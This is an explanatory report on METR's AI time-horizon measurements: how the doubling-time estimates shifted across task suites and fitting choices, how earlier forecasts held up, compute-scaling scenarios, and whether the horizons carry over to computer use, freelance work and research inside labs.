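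Changing the task suite had a clearer effect. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the TH1 horizons for the earliest models, so this is weaker evidence that the long-run trend doesn't depend on the tasks.

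There could also be an error in the other direction if METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, so strong models' horizons would be too short as well, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for the information needed.

In *Against the METR Graph*, published by Transformer in January 2026, Nathan Witkin is more sceptical of the trend. He argues that similar growth on other benchmarks, which METR's defenders often cite when its tasks are criticised, proves little because those benchmarks have many of the same faults. Many use guessed human times, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and the leading developers train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks.

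The last of these faults is the most serious for the trend. Guessed times and unrealistic tasks could make every horizon wrong by a similar factor, which wouldn't change the doubling time. But if developers train more heavily for such tasks each year, horizons will grow faster than the ability to do ordinary work. Keeping most tasks private stops developers from training on those tasks, but not on similar ones. Another benchmark of well-specified tasks with automatic scoring couldn't show whether this is happening, because training could raise its scores in the same way.

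A different definition of the horizon can change the trend even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed success threshold with the success rate of the people METR timed. A model's horizon is then the longest task at which it is more reliable than those people, which is where the two success curves cross. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If the faster trend continued, models would reach human-level horizons around 2026 or 2027.

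Much of this speed comes from the slopes of the two curves. If the model's slope is b and the human slope is a smaller a, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon produces b/(b − a) doublings of the crossing point. With slopes of 0.8 and 0.6, that is four doublings, so a doubling time of 6.8 months becomes 1.7 months. With a human slope of 0.5, it would be about 2.6 months. The result therefore depends heavily on how steeply human success falls with task length. METR's human results don't measure that slope well, because boredom and pay incentives caused many of the failures.

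Even if all the horizons were accurate, they might not show what kind of growth they follow. Moss fitted four patterns to the TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2. In one, horizons grow exponentially, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1). In another, growth keeps accelerating. A third can be slower or faster than exponential, and the fourth levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but they make very different predictions:

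| Growth pattern | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Flexible | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The METR researcher who replied to Moss expected the full data since 2019 to favour either exponential growth or something slightly faster. Moss then refitted the four patterns with the older models included, and they still fitted about equally well. The flexible pattern showed faster than exponential growth, but the data couldn't rule out that horizons would eventually level off.

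## How fast have horizons grown, and how good have extrapolations been?

Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and the best public models of November 2026, METR's 50% horizon grew from about two seconds to 27 hours. That is 15 or 16 doublings, or one every six months on average. Growth was slower at first and faster later, and METR changed its tasks twice during this period.

| Model | Released | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
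|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | TH1 | about 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | TH1 | about 9 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | TH1 | about 36 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.1 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | TH1.1 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.1 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | 15 minutes (TH1) |
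| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.1 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 20 minutes (TH1) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 25 minutes (TH1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1, corrected | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | added May 2026 | TH1.1, corrected | outside the suite's reliable range | – | – |
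| Best public models | by November 2026 | TH2 | up to 27 hours | – | – |

The 50% horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 are the ones METR published in January 2026, before it fixed its regularisation mistake. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the corrected value for Claude Opus 4.5 should be between 4 hours 16 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes.

METR also skips some models. In the summer of 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a measured horizon, and METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. A trend fitted to these values therefore covers only the best models that METR had time to measure.

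### How to fit a doubling time

To get a doubling time, METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date, and fits a straight line:

log₂ h = a + b × d

Here h is the 50% horizon and d is the date in days. Adding 1 to log₂ h doubles h, so the doubling time is 1/b days. A line through the six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 in the table has a slope b of 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of 137 days. METR uses more models and gets 131 days. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 to the six shortens the doubling time by only a week, even though its horizon is more than twice that of any of them.

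The choice of years matters more, as does the choice of suite. These are METR's estimates from January 2026, with 95% intervals where it gave them:

| Models in the fit | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using TH1 values for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The well-known doubling time of seven months comes from fitting all the data since 2019, while the figure of about four months comes from fitting only models since 2023 on TH1.1. Of the 65-day difference, 31 days come from leaving out the older models and 34 from the new tasks. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) refitted METR's data in October 2026 and got 129 days for models since 2023, so another nine months of releases had hardly changed that estimate.

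The new tasks had a larger effect than the intervals suggest. The TH1.1 estimate of 131 days is just inside the TH1 interval, but that interval includes the variation expected from replacing every task, and the two suites have most of their tasks in common.

Fits to a single year are even less reliable because they use only a handful of models. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated in August that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, METR's TH1.1 fit gave a doubling time of 89 days for 2024 and 2025 together.

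### The new suite and the 27-hour result

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

Longer tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours, with only two people per task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is more time than people spent on all of TH1. It would still give only two timings per task, and the estimate doesn't allow for people who fail or give up.

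METR's new suite, TH2, has harder tasks whose answers can still be checked. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the tasks METR added are estimated to take humans far longer than the original ones. On TH2, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The new estimate of 3.6 months (about 110 days) falls between the TH1.1 estimates for models since 2023 (131 days) and for models since 2024 (89 days). Much of the drop in the headline figure, from seven months to four to 3.6, comes from changes in the years and tasks that METR used rather than from faster progress.

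A rough check supports a doubling time of around four months. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings. Each doubling took an average of 4.4 months if the 27-hour model came out in November 2026, or 3.9 months if it came out two months earlier.

Starting from Claude Opus 4.6 gives a very different doubling time of about eight months, slower than the original trend, because its 12 hours and the later 27 hours are only 1.2 doublings apart. But the two values come from different suites, and a model can have quite different horizons on each, as GPT-5 did when METR moved to TH1.1. Working backwards from 27 hours at 3.6 months per doubling gives the best model of February 2026 a horizon of only about four and a half hours on TH2, slightly below the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval on TH1.1. So either growth slowed sharply in 2026, or TH1.1 gave Claude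 Opus 4.6 a much longer horizon than TH2 would have. METR's own fit favours the second explanation, as do the corrections that Barry tried, several of which reduced the 12 hours to between five and six.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots that show how well the time a task takes humans predicts success, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues' report includes an appendix of diagnostics for its horizons and a section of robustness checks.

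Press coverage has mixed up several of these numbers. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR's figure is 27 hours, about two thirds of a 40-hour week. At the current pace, that difference is about two months of progress, so the "week" is probably a generous rounding of the same result. METR's figure is also a 50% horizon, meaning that the model would fail half of the tasks of that length. Faisal adds that METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but the original estimate was seven months.

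Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, discusses a nearly identical number, 26.7 hours, for the best models of 1 September 2026, but it is an 80% horizon rather than a 50% one. It comes from converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. For the models in the table above, the 80% horizon was between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. If that still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly three to seven hours, which would make the converted figure four to ten times too long.

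### Has growth sped up for good?

In its 2025 paper, METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than the other two. METR also rejects curves that level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data could greatly change the estimated ceiling. Moss's later fits couldn't distinguish between four kinds of growth, which suggests that the choice is less clear for the TH1.1 data.

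The simplest account of the record since then is exponential growth that sped up around 2024. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with length among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, which could explain part of the speedup. GPT-4o had a horizon of 5 minutes, so 2.6 of the six doublings between it and Claude Opus 4.5 happened below 30 minutes, where a doubling required little added ability.

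But this can't explain the whole change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 both had horizons well past 30 minutes, and the horizon still doubled every 3.7 months from the first to the second.

Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings would take a total of 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months, after which the horizon would be infinite. An infinite horizon makes sense if, beyond some length, longer tasks are no harder.

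Cotra gives a reason to think there might be. Nobody can usefully split the debugging of one failing test among several people, but a month-long software project already divides into parts, and writing the plan down often helps. Projects that take years of labour nearly always consist of smaller milestones. If every large project could be fully broken down this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size, with some assigning the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project rely on shared understanding that isn't written in the tickets. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and could keep far more detailed records than a human team would tolerate.

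The other reason is that AI could speed up AI research. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times faster. If better models keep shortening the time it takes to build the next ones, doubling times should keep falling.

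The horizons don't show this yet. If doubling times had fallen steadily since 2024, the November 2026 estimate would have been below 89 days, but it was about 110. This is a weak test because the suite changed. Also, an acceleration that began in the last few months would barely affect a line that is also fitted to much older models.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about the TH1.1 release, proposes instead that the faster growth is temporary. Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. The post attributes the change to reinforcement learning. At first, this used so little of developers' computing power that they could multiply the amount many times at modest cost. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, its computing power can grow only as fast as the total does. The author expected growth to slow during 2026 or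 2027 and return to a doubling every seven months. Even then, two years at the faster rate would have left horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

Some evidence from other benchmarks fits this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of earlier results for that benchmark, too little to detect a change reliably.

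A commenter on the forum post thought the 80% horizons already showed the slowdown, having grown quickly up to o3 and then returned to their earlier slope. The table only partly supports this. From o3's 20 minutes in April 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February 2026, the 80% horizon doubled about every 5.4 months. That is slower than the 50% horizon over the same period but faster than the old trend, though the models were tested on different task suites.

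As of November 2026, METR's 3.6-month doubling time does not support a return to seven months. The forecast window runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong. For now, a steady exponential at the post-2024 pace fits best, because nobody has measured an acceleration or a slowdown from that pace.

### The March 2025 extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to predict that within five years AI systems could do many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would have to double about 7.4 times to reach that length, which would take until the middle of 2029 at seven months per doubling. They also noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but that estimate was based on only six models.

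Here is how both rates have done so far, starting from 59 minutes in February 2025:

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Best measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours (GPT-5, TH1) |
| November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours (Claude Opus 4.5, TH1) |
| February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 7.1 hours | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1) |
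| November 2026 | 7.7 hours | 36 hours | up to 27 hours (TH2) |

The headline rate predicted horizons that were too short from the start, and by November 2026 the measured horizon was 3.5 times the prediction. The faster rate's predictions were very close for the first nine months, then too low in February and too high in November. Those last two errors are about as large as the differences between suites, so they may be weak evidence about the growth itself.

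The seven-month trend was based on six years of data, but it predicted the next 20 months worse than a trend fitted to six recent models. Favouring the newest data would sometimes have failed too. Greenblatt writes that, before GPT-5, there were reasonably strong arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that.

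### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. At the time, the longest METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend would have raised that to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

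Less than two months later she called this much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. She no longer thought it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at that pace. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 for the kinds of software task in METR's suite.

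With a few weeks of the year left, the January forecast looks very good and the March revision looks too high. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would take almost seven more months to grow from 27 hours to 100.

But Cotra's March forecast seems to have been about right on the pace. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 96 hours at the end of December. Most of the apparent error comes from the starting point, which she had warned readers not to take literally. If METR could still measure the latest models reliably on TH1.1, it might well find horizons much closer to 100 hours than to 27, and the January forecast would then be the one that was wrong. Both forecasts were about METR's older tasks, and she had suspected that her colleagues would struggle to create similar tasks long enough to show which forecast was right.

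### AI 2027's curve

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. One of its charts shows 80% horizons growing faster than exponentially and reaching about four hours at the end of 2025.

When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter replying to tdo called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model in 2025 would reach eight times that. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon of the models METR had measured by the end of the year, but its 80% horizon was 42 minutes, less than a fifth of what the curve required. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. Another commenter noted that the scenario had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test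 of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August, when the best models scored about 75%.

If the newest models have 80% horizons of three to seven hours, as the earlier ratios suggest, then models reached the curve's level for the end of 2025 about a year late. By then, the curve had risen to much longer tasks.

The scenario did better on a different measure. Lifland and colleagues, who include some of its original authors, calculate that the 1.7-fold acceleration they infer from METR's estimate is five months ahead of the scenario. The acceleration also surprised them, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of one that large in November 2026.

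So the curve overestimated how fast horizons would grow, while the scenario, if anything, underestimated how fast AI would speed up research. AI may have sped up research at Anthropic before it reached the horizons that the scenario assumed this would require. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, and at the low end of its range the discrepancy would be much smaller. In either case, the link between a horizon and its effect on research is looser than the scenario assumed. The update says that all its authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It gives the METR estimate as the biggest single reason, and bases its simple extrapolations on things like research judgement and staff productivity instead of horizons.

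### What happens if computing power grows more slowly?

A trend line can't show what would make growth stop, because it leaves out the causes of growth. The most obvious candidate for a cause is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *METR time horizons now 10x year* cites work by Whitfill and colleagues, who found that training compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year. Horizons had grown at about the same rate, doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year.

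Suppose the horizon is proportional to Cᵏ, where C is training compute. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year and horizons grow 3.3-fold, k is ln 3.3 / ln 3.5, or about 0.95, so doubling compute almost doubles the horizon. If compute only doubled each year, horizons would double every 12.6 months, and if it grew 50% a year, every 21.5 months.

This k combines the direct effect of compute with the effects of everything else that improved over the same years, including algorithms. If algorithms would have improved just as fast with less compute, horizon growth would slow less than these figures suggest. But developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need compute, so algorithmic progress would probably slow somewhat too.

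The growth since 2024 doesn't fit the old relationship. Horizons grew about tenfold a year without a matching rise in compute growth, so k would have to be about 1.8 to fit the new growth. The forum post takes this as evidence that progress depends less on compute than people had thought, because developers can find methods, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, that add a lot of ability for a small share of the total compute. But a new method may raise the horizon only once, after which further growth would again depend on compute or on finding another such method.

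The post's author notes, however, that effective compute, which includes the gains from better algorithms, has also been growing about tenfold a year. Horizons may therefore have become more closely tied to effective compute than they were before 2024, although the author thinks coincidence is more likely.

How long it takes to get from 27 hours to a working month depends heavily on which of these is right:

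| Assumption | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of November 2026 continues | 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| Old relationship, compute grows 3.5-fold a year | 7 months | mid-2028 |
| Old relationship, compute doubles each year | 12.6 months | August 2029 |
| Old relationship, compute grows by half each year | 21.5 months | August 2031 |

The last two rows apply only if compute growth slows immediately. The forum post puts the limit later, at around 2030, after which continued growth would cost trillions of dollars. If horizons keep doubling every seven months or faster, they will pass a working month well before then. A slowdown in compute growth would then mainly affect how soon horizons reach a year or more. METR has no tasks that long, and if Cotra is right, a longer task may just be several shorter ones.

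## Does a horizon measured on software tasks predict success at other work?

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of work, using results from nine existing benchmarks. These were its estimates in July 2025:

| Kind of work | Benchmarks | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
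|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own software and research tasks | TH1 | about 100 minutes | about 4 months since 2024 |
| Science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming | GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or a website | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | measured as time between failures | about 20 months |
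| Answering questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful value | – |

Horizons on METR's software tasks were in the middle of the group that includes science and mathematics. Horizons on computer use were far shorter but grew about as fast, so they were roughly two years behind. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

However, METR inferred almost all of these values from scores that others had published. It ran only one model itself, on a set of video questions. For several benchmarks it had only an overall score, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope of the success curve, so it assumed the average slope from its software tasks, about 0.87 in the log-logistic formula.

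The assumed slope matters most when a model does very well or very badly. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark where every task takes people two minutes. A slope of 0.87 gives a horizon of 10 minutes, and a slope of 0.5 gives 32 minutes. If the model scores 95%, the same slopes give one hour and 12 hours.

Many of the human times were rough too. For the AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For another set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself. METR warns that each benchmark's result is noisy, and it puts more weight on the overall pattern.

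These benchmarks also cover few domains. They test hardly any of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### Horizons from guessed human times

*WeirdML* is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems, such as recognising a shape from a cloud of points that are mostly noise. Its creator couldn't afford to time people on them, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses four language models' estimates of how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores on each problem.

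The resulting 50% horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8). The trend is close to METR's, but 38 hours is about three times METR's value for the same model.

Most of that difference could come from the four models' time estimates, which sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Before looking at the models' answers, the creator had estimated times for three problems himself. His estimates were a third of theirs for the easiest score and an eighth for the hardest. Adjusting all the times to match his brings the horizons close to METR's and lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months. The doubling time changes because the models seem to have overestimated the times for long tasks by a larger factor than for short ones.

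The benchmark also shows how two tasks can take people equally long but differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the creator counted only very high scores than when he counted only low ones. He suggests that a low score on one problem may require a lot of routine code, while a very high score on another may require little code but a brilliant idea. A person might spend a day on either, but a model has a much bigger advantage at writing routine code.

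### Computer use in 2026

METR based its estimate for computer use on OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) replaces these with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a PDF tutorial, find the right amount in messy receipts, look up the order in an email account and a bank account, and notice a new email that changes what it should do. It also has to spot an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

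The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning, completed 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 levelled off at around 13%, though it used less than a fifth as many tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a corrected version of the old benchmark.

These two scores give a rough horizon if we assume that every task took the median time for its benchmark. A log-logistic curve through both scores then has a slope of 0.77 and a 50% horizon of about 17 minutes. METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, on software tasks. The horizon for computer use would still be about 40 times shorter, or about 20 times shorter if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the bottom of its interval. The gap METR found in 2025 may have shrunk a little, but it hasn't closed.

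The slope of 0.77 is close to the slopes METR finds for software, so on average, longer computer tasks seem to be harder for agents by about as much as longer software tasks are. But the slope comes from comparing two-minute tasks with tasks 48 times as long, and the new tasks also include difficulties that the old ones mostly lacked. Among the new tasks, human effort predicts difficulty for agents less reliably. The researchers found that tasks people consider easy often remain hard for agents, and concluded that progress on horizons carries over only partly to this kind of work.

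The reasons for failure have also changed. In the original OSWorld study, 75% of failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks, which better software could plausibly fix. Agents on *OSWORLD 2.0* handle individual actions well, but they forget constraints, miss messages that arrive during the task, guess when they should ask the user, and submit work without checking it. They spend less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors.

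Models also do much of the work on tasks they fail. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available points. Assuming its completed tasks earned full marks, the tasks it failed earned about 43% of their points on average. A user who can finish a half-done expense claim may find that useful, but the task counts as a failure when a horizon is calculated.

### When longer tasks aren't harder

A horizon makes sense only if success falls as tasks get longer. METR left a benchmark out of its main comparison when, for most models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. When length affects failure that little, a small change in a model's score would produce a very large change in its horizon.

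Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video. But the length of a video is a poor measure of how hard the work is, because a person can skip through an hour-long video and answer in a few minutes.

METR tested whether long videos seemed easy only because most of the footage was irrelevant. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which the benchmark lists the segments needed for the answer. Doubling the length of those segments lowered accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. METR's explanation is that answering a question about a longer video doesn't require getting more steps right.

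Even in software, a plausible measure of a task's size can fail to predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with what the client paid, so a "price horizon" for o1 would be meaningless, even though clients presumably pay more for jobs that take longer.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, work in the opposite direction and infer human time from models' results. They use item-response theory, in which the probability that a model completes a task is

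P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. They estimate all three from models' successes and failures on several benchmarks. Using METR's tasks, they fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. With this line, they can assign a human time to any task that enough models have attempted.

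The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks (R² = 0.81). This leaves room for large errors on single tasks, because the tasks range from about a second to many hours. If they were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the typical error for one task would be about a factor of four.

Liu and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every six months and describe this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because they use METR's tasks to convert difficulty into hours. The conversion also assumes that tasks models fail more often take people longer, which is what one would want to test in a new domain. If many models fail a two-minute computer task because they click in the wrong place, *BRIDGE* will overestimate how long the task takes a person. Liu and colleagues report good agreement with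 human times for software bugs and cybersecurity problems, but those are similar to the tasks they used to calibrate the method.

### Messy work and judgement

Even within software and research, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task, whether mistakes are irreversible, and whether the agent must find information it wasn't given. None of them scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

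Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but their success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This is decent evidence that agents aren't improving only on tidy work, though none of the tasks were as messy as writing a paper.

Automatic scoring also misses problems that a colleague would notice. In August 2025, METR published a review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing solutions that METR reviewed was good enough to merge without changes. Common problems included missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. A horizon based on whether a maintainer would accept the code would have been much shorter than one based on the tests.

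In their November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks where success depends on judgement. The results appear in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

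Models do seem to be improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. Scores like these have no natural unit, so researchers can't easily tell whether moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is one doubling of ability or five.

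In interviews summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers similarly criticised the research judgement of the agents they work with and complained about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

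Results on paid freelance work are more favourable. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an agent's version of a real freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

That is a 27-fold rise in the odds of success in 13 months. If success on these projects fell with length as it does on METR's tasks, the horizon would have doubled five or six times in that period, which is faster than METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. So models don't always improve more slowly at work without automatic scoring, even if they started from a much lower level.

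Freelance projects probably suit agents better than research does partly because their instructions are more complete. A client writes the brief for someone who has never worked with them, so it has to contain most of what the freelancer needs. An employee is expected to know already what the organisation cares about and which findings its readers will consider important. A model can therefore match a freelancer on a well-described project and still do worse than an employee whose work depends on that knowledge.

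### What 27 hours means for an employee

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs: the people METR times have little context, horizons differ between domains, and most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks. These reasons apply equally to a 27-hour horizon.

Lack of context alone makes a large difference to how long a task takes. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff. At those ratios, 27 hours of a contractor's work would take a staff member 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

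OpenAI's figures are in the same range. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed tasks from its researchers without human intervention. The success rates below come from The Rundown AI, and the horizons come from a log-logistic curve through the midpoints of the two time bands.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
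| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon in October was about a twelfth of METR's 27-hour horizon. It had doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's. The 80% horizon barely changed, but it lies far outside the two time bands and depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

The comparison is also weakened because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and the mix changed during the year. Success rates would rise even with the same model if the researchers learned which tasks suited the agents, and would understate the models' progress if they began handing over more ambitious work.

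Success rates also varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are technical work inside the same company, so a single horizon for "AI research" would leave out a difference that a manager needs to know about.

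Naam uses the data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to argue that charts based on METR's horizons are badly misleading. Others had extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September. Naam finds that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal results and 177 times the one in Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

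Naam is right that these horizons are much shorter than the benchmark suggests, but a ratio of 133 exaggerates the gap, because 26.7 hours is probably several times too long for an 80% horizon. A horizon of three to seven hours would be 15 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as given, for example because the agent lacks access to a file. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but a researcher with a deadline may assign one without knowing it.

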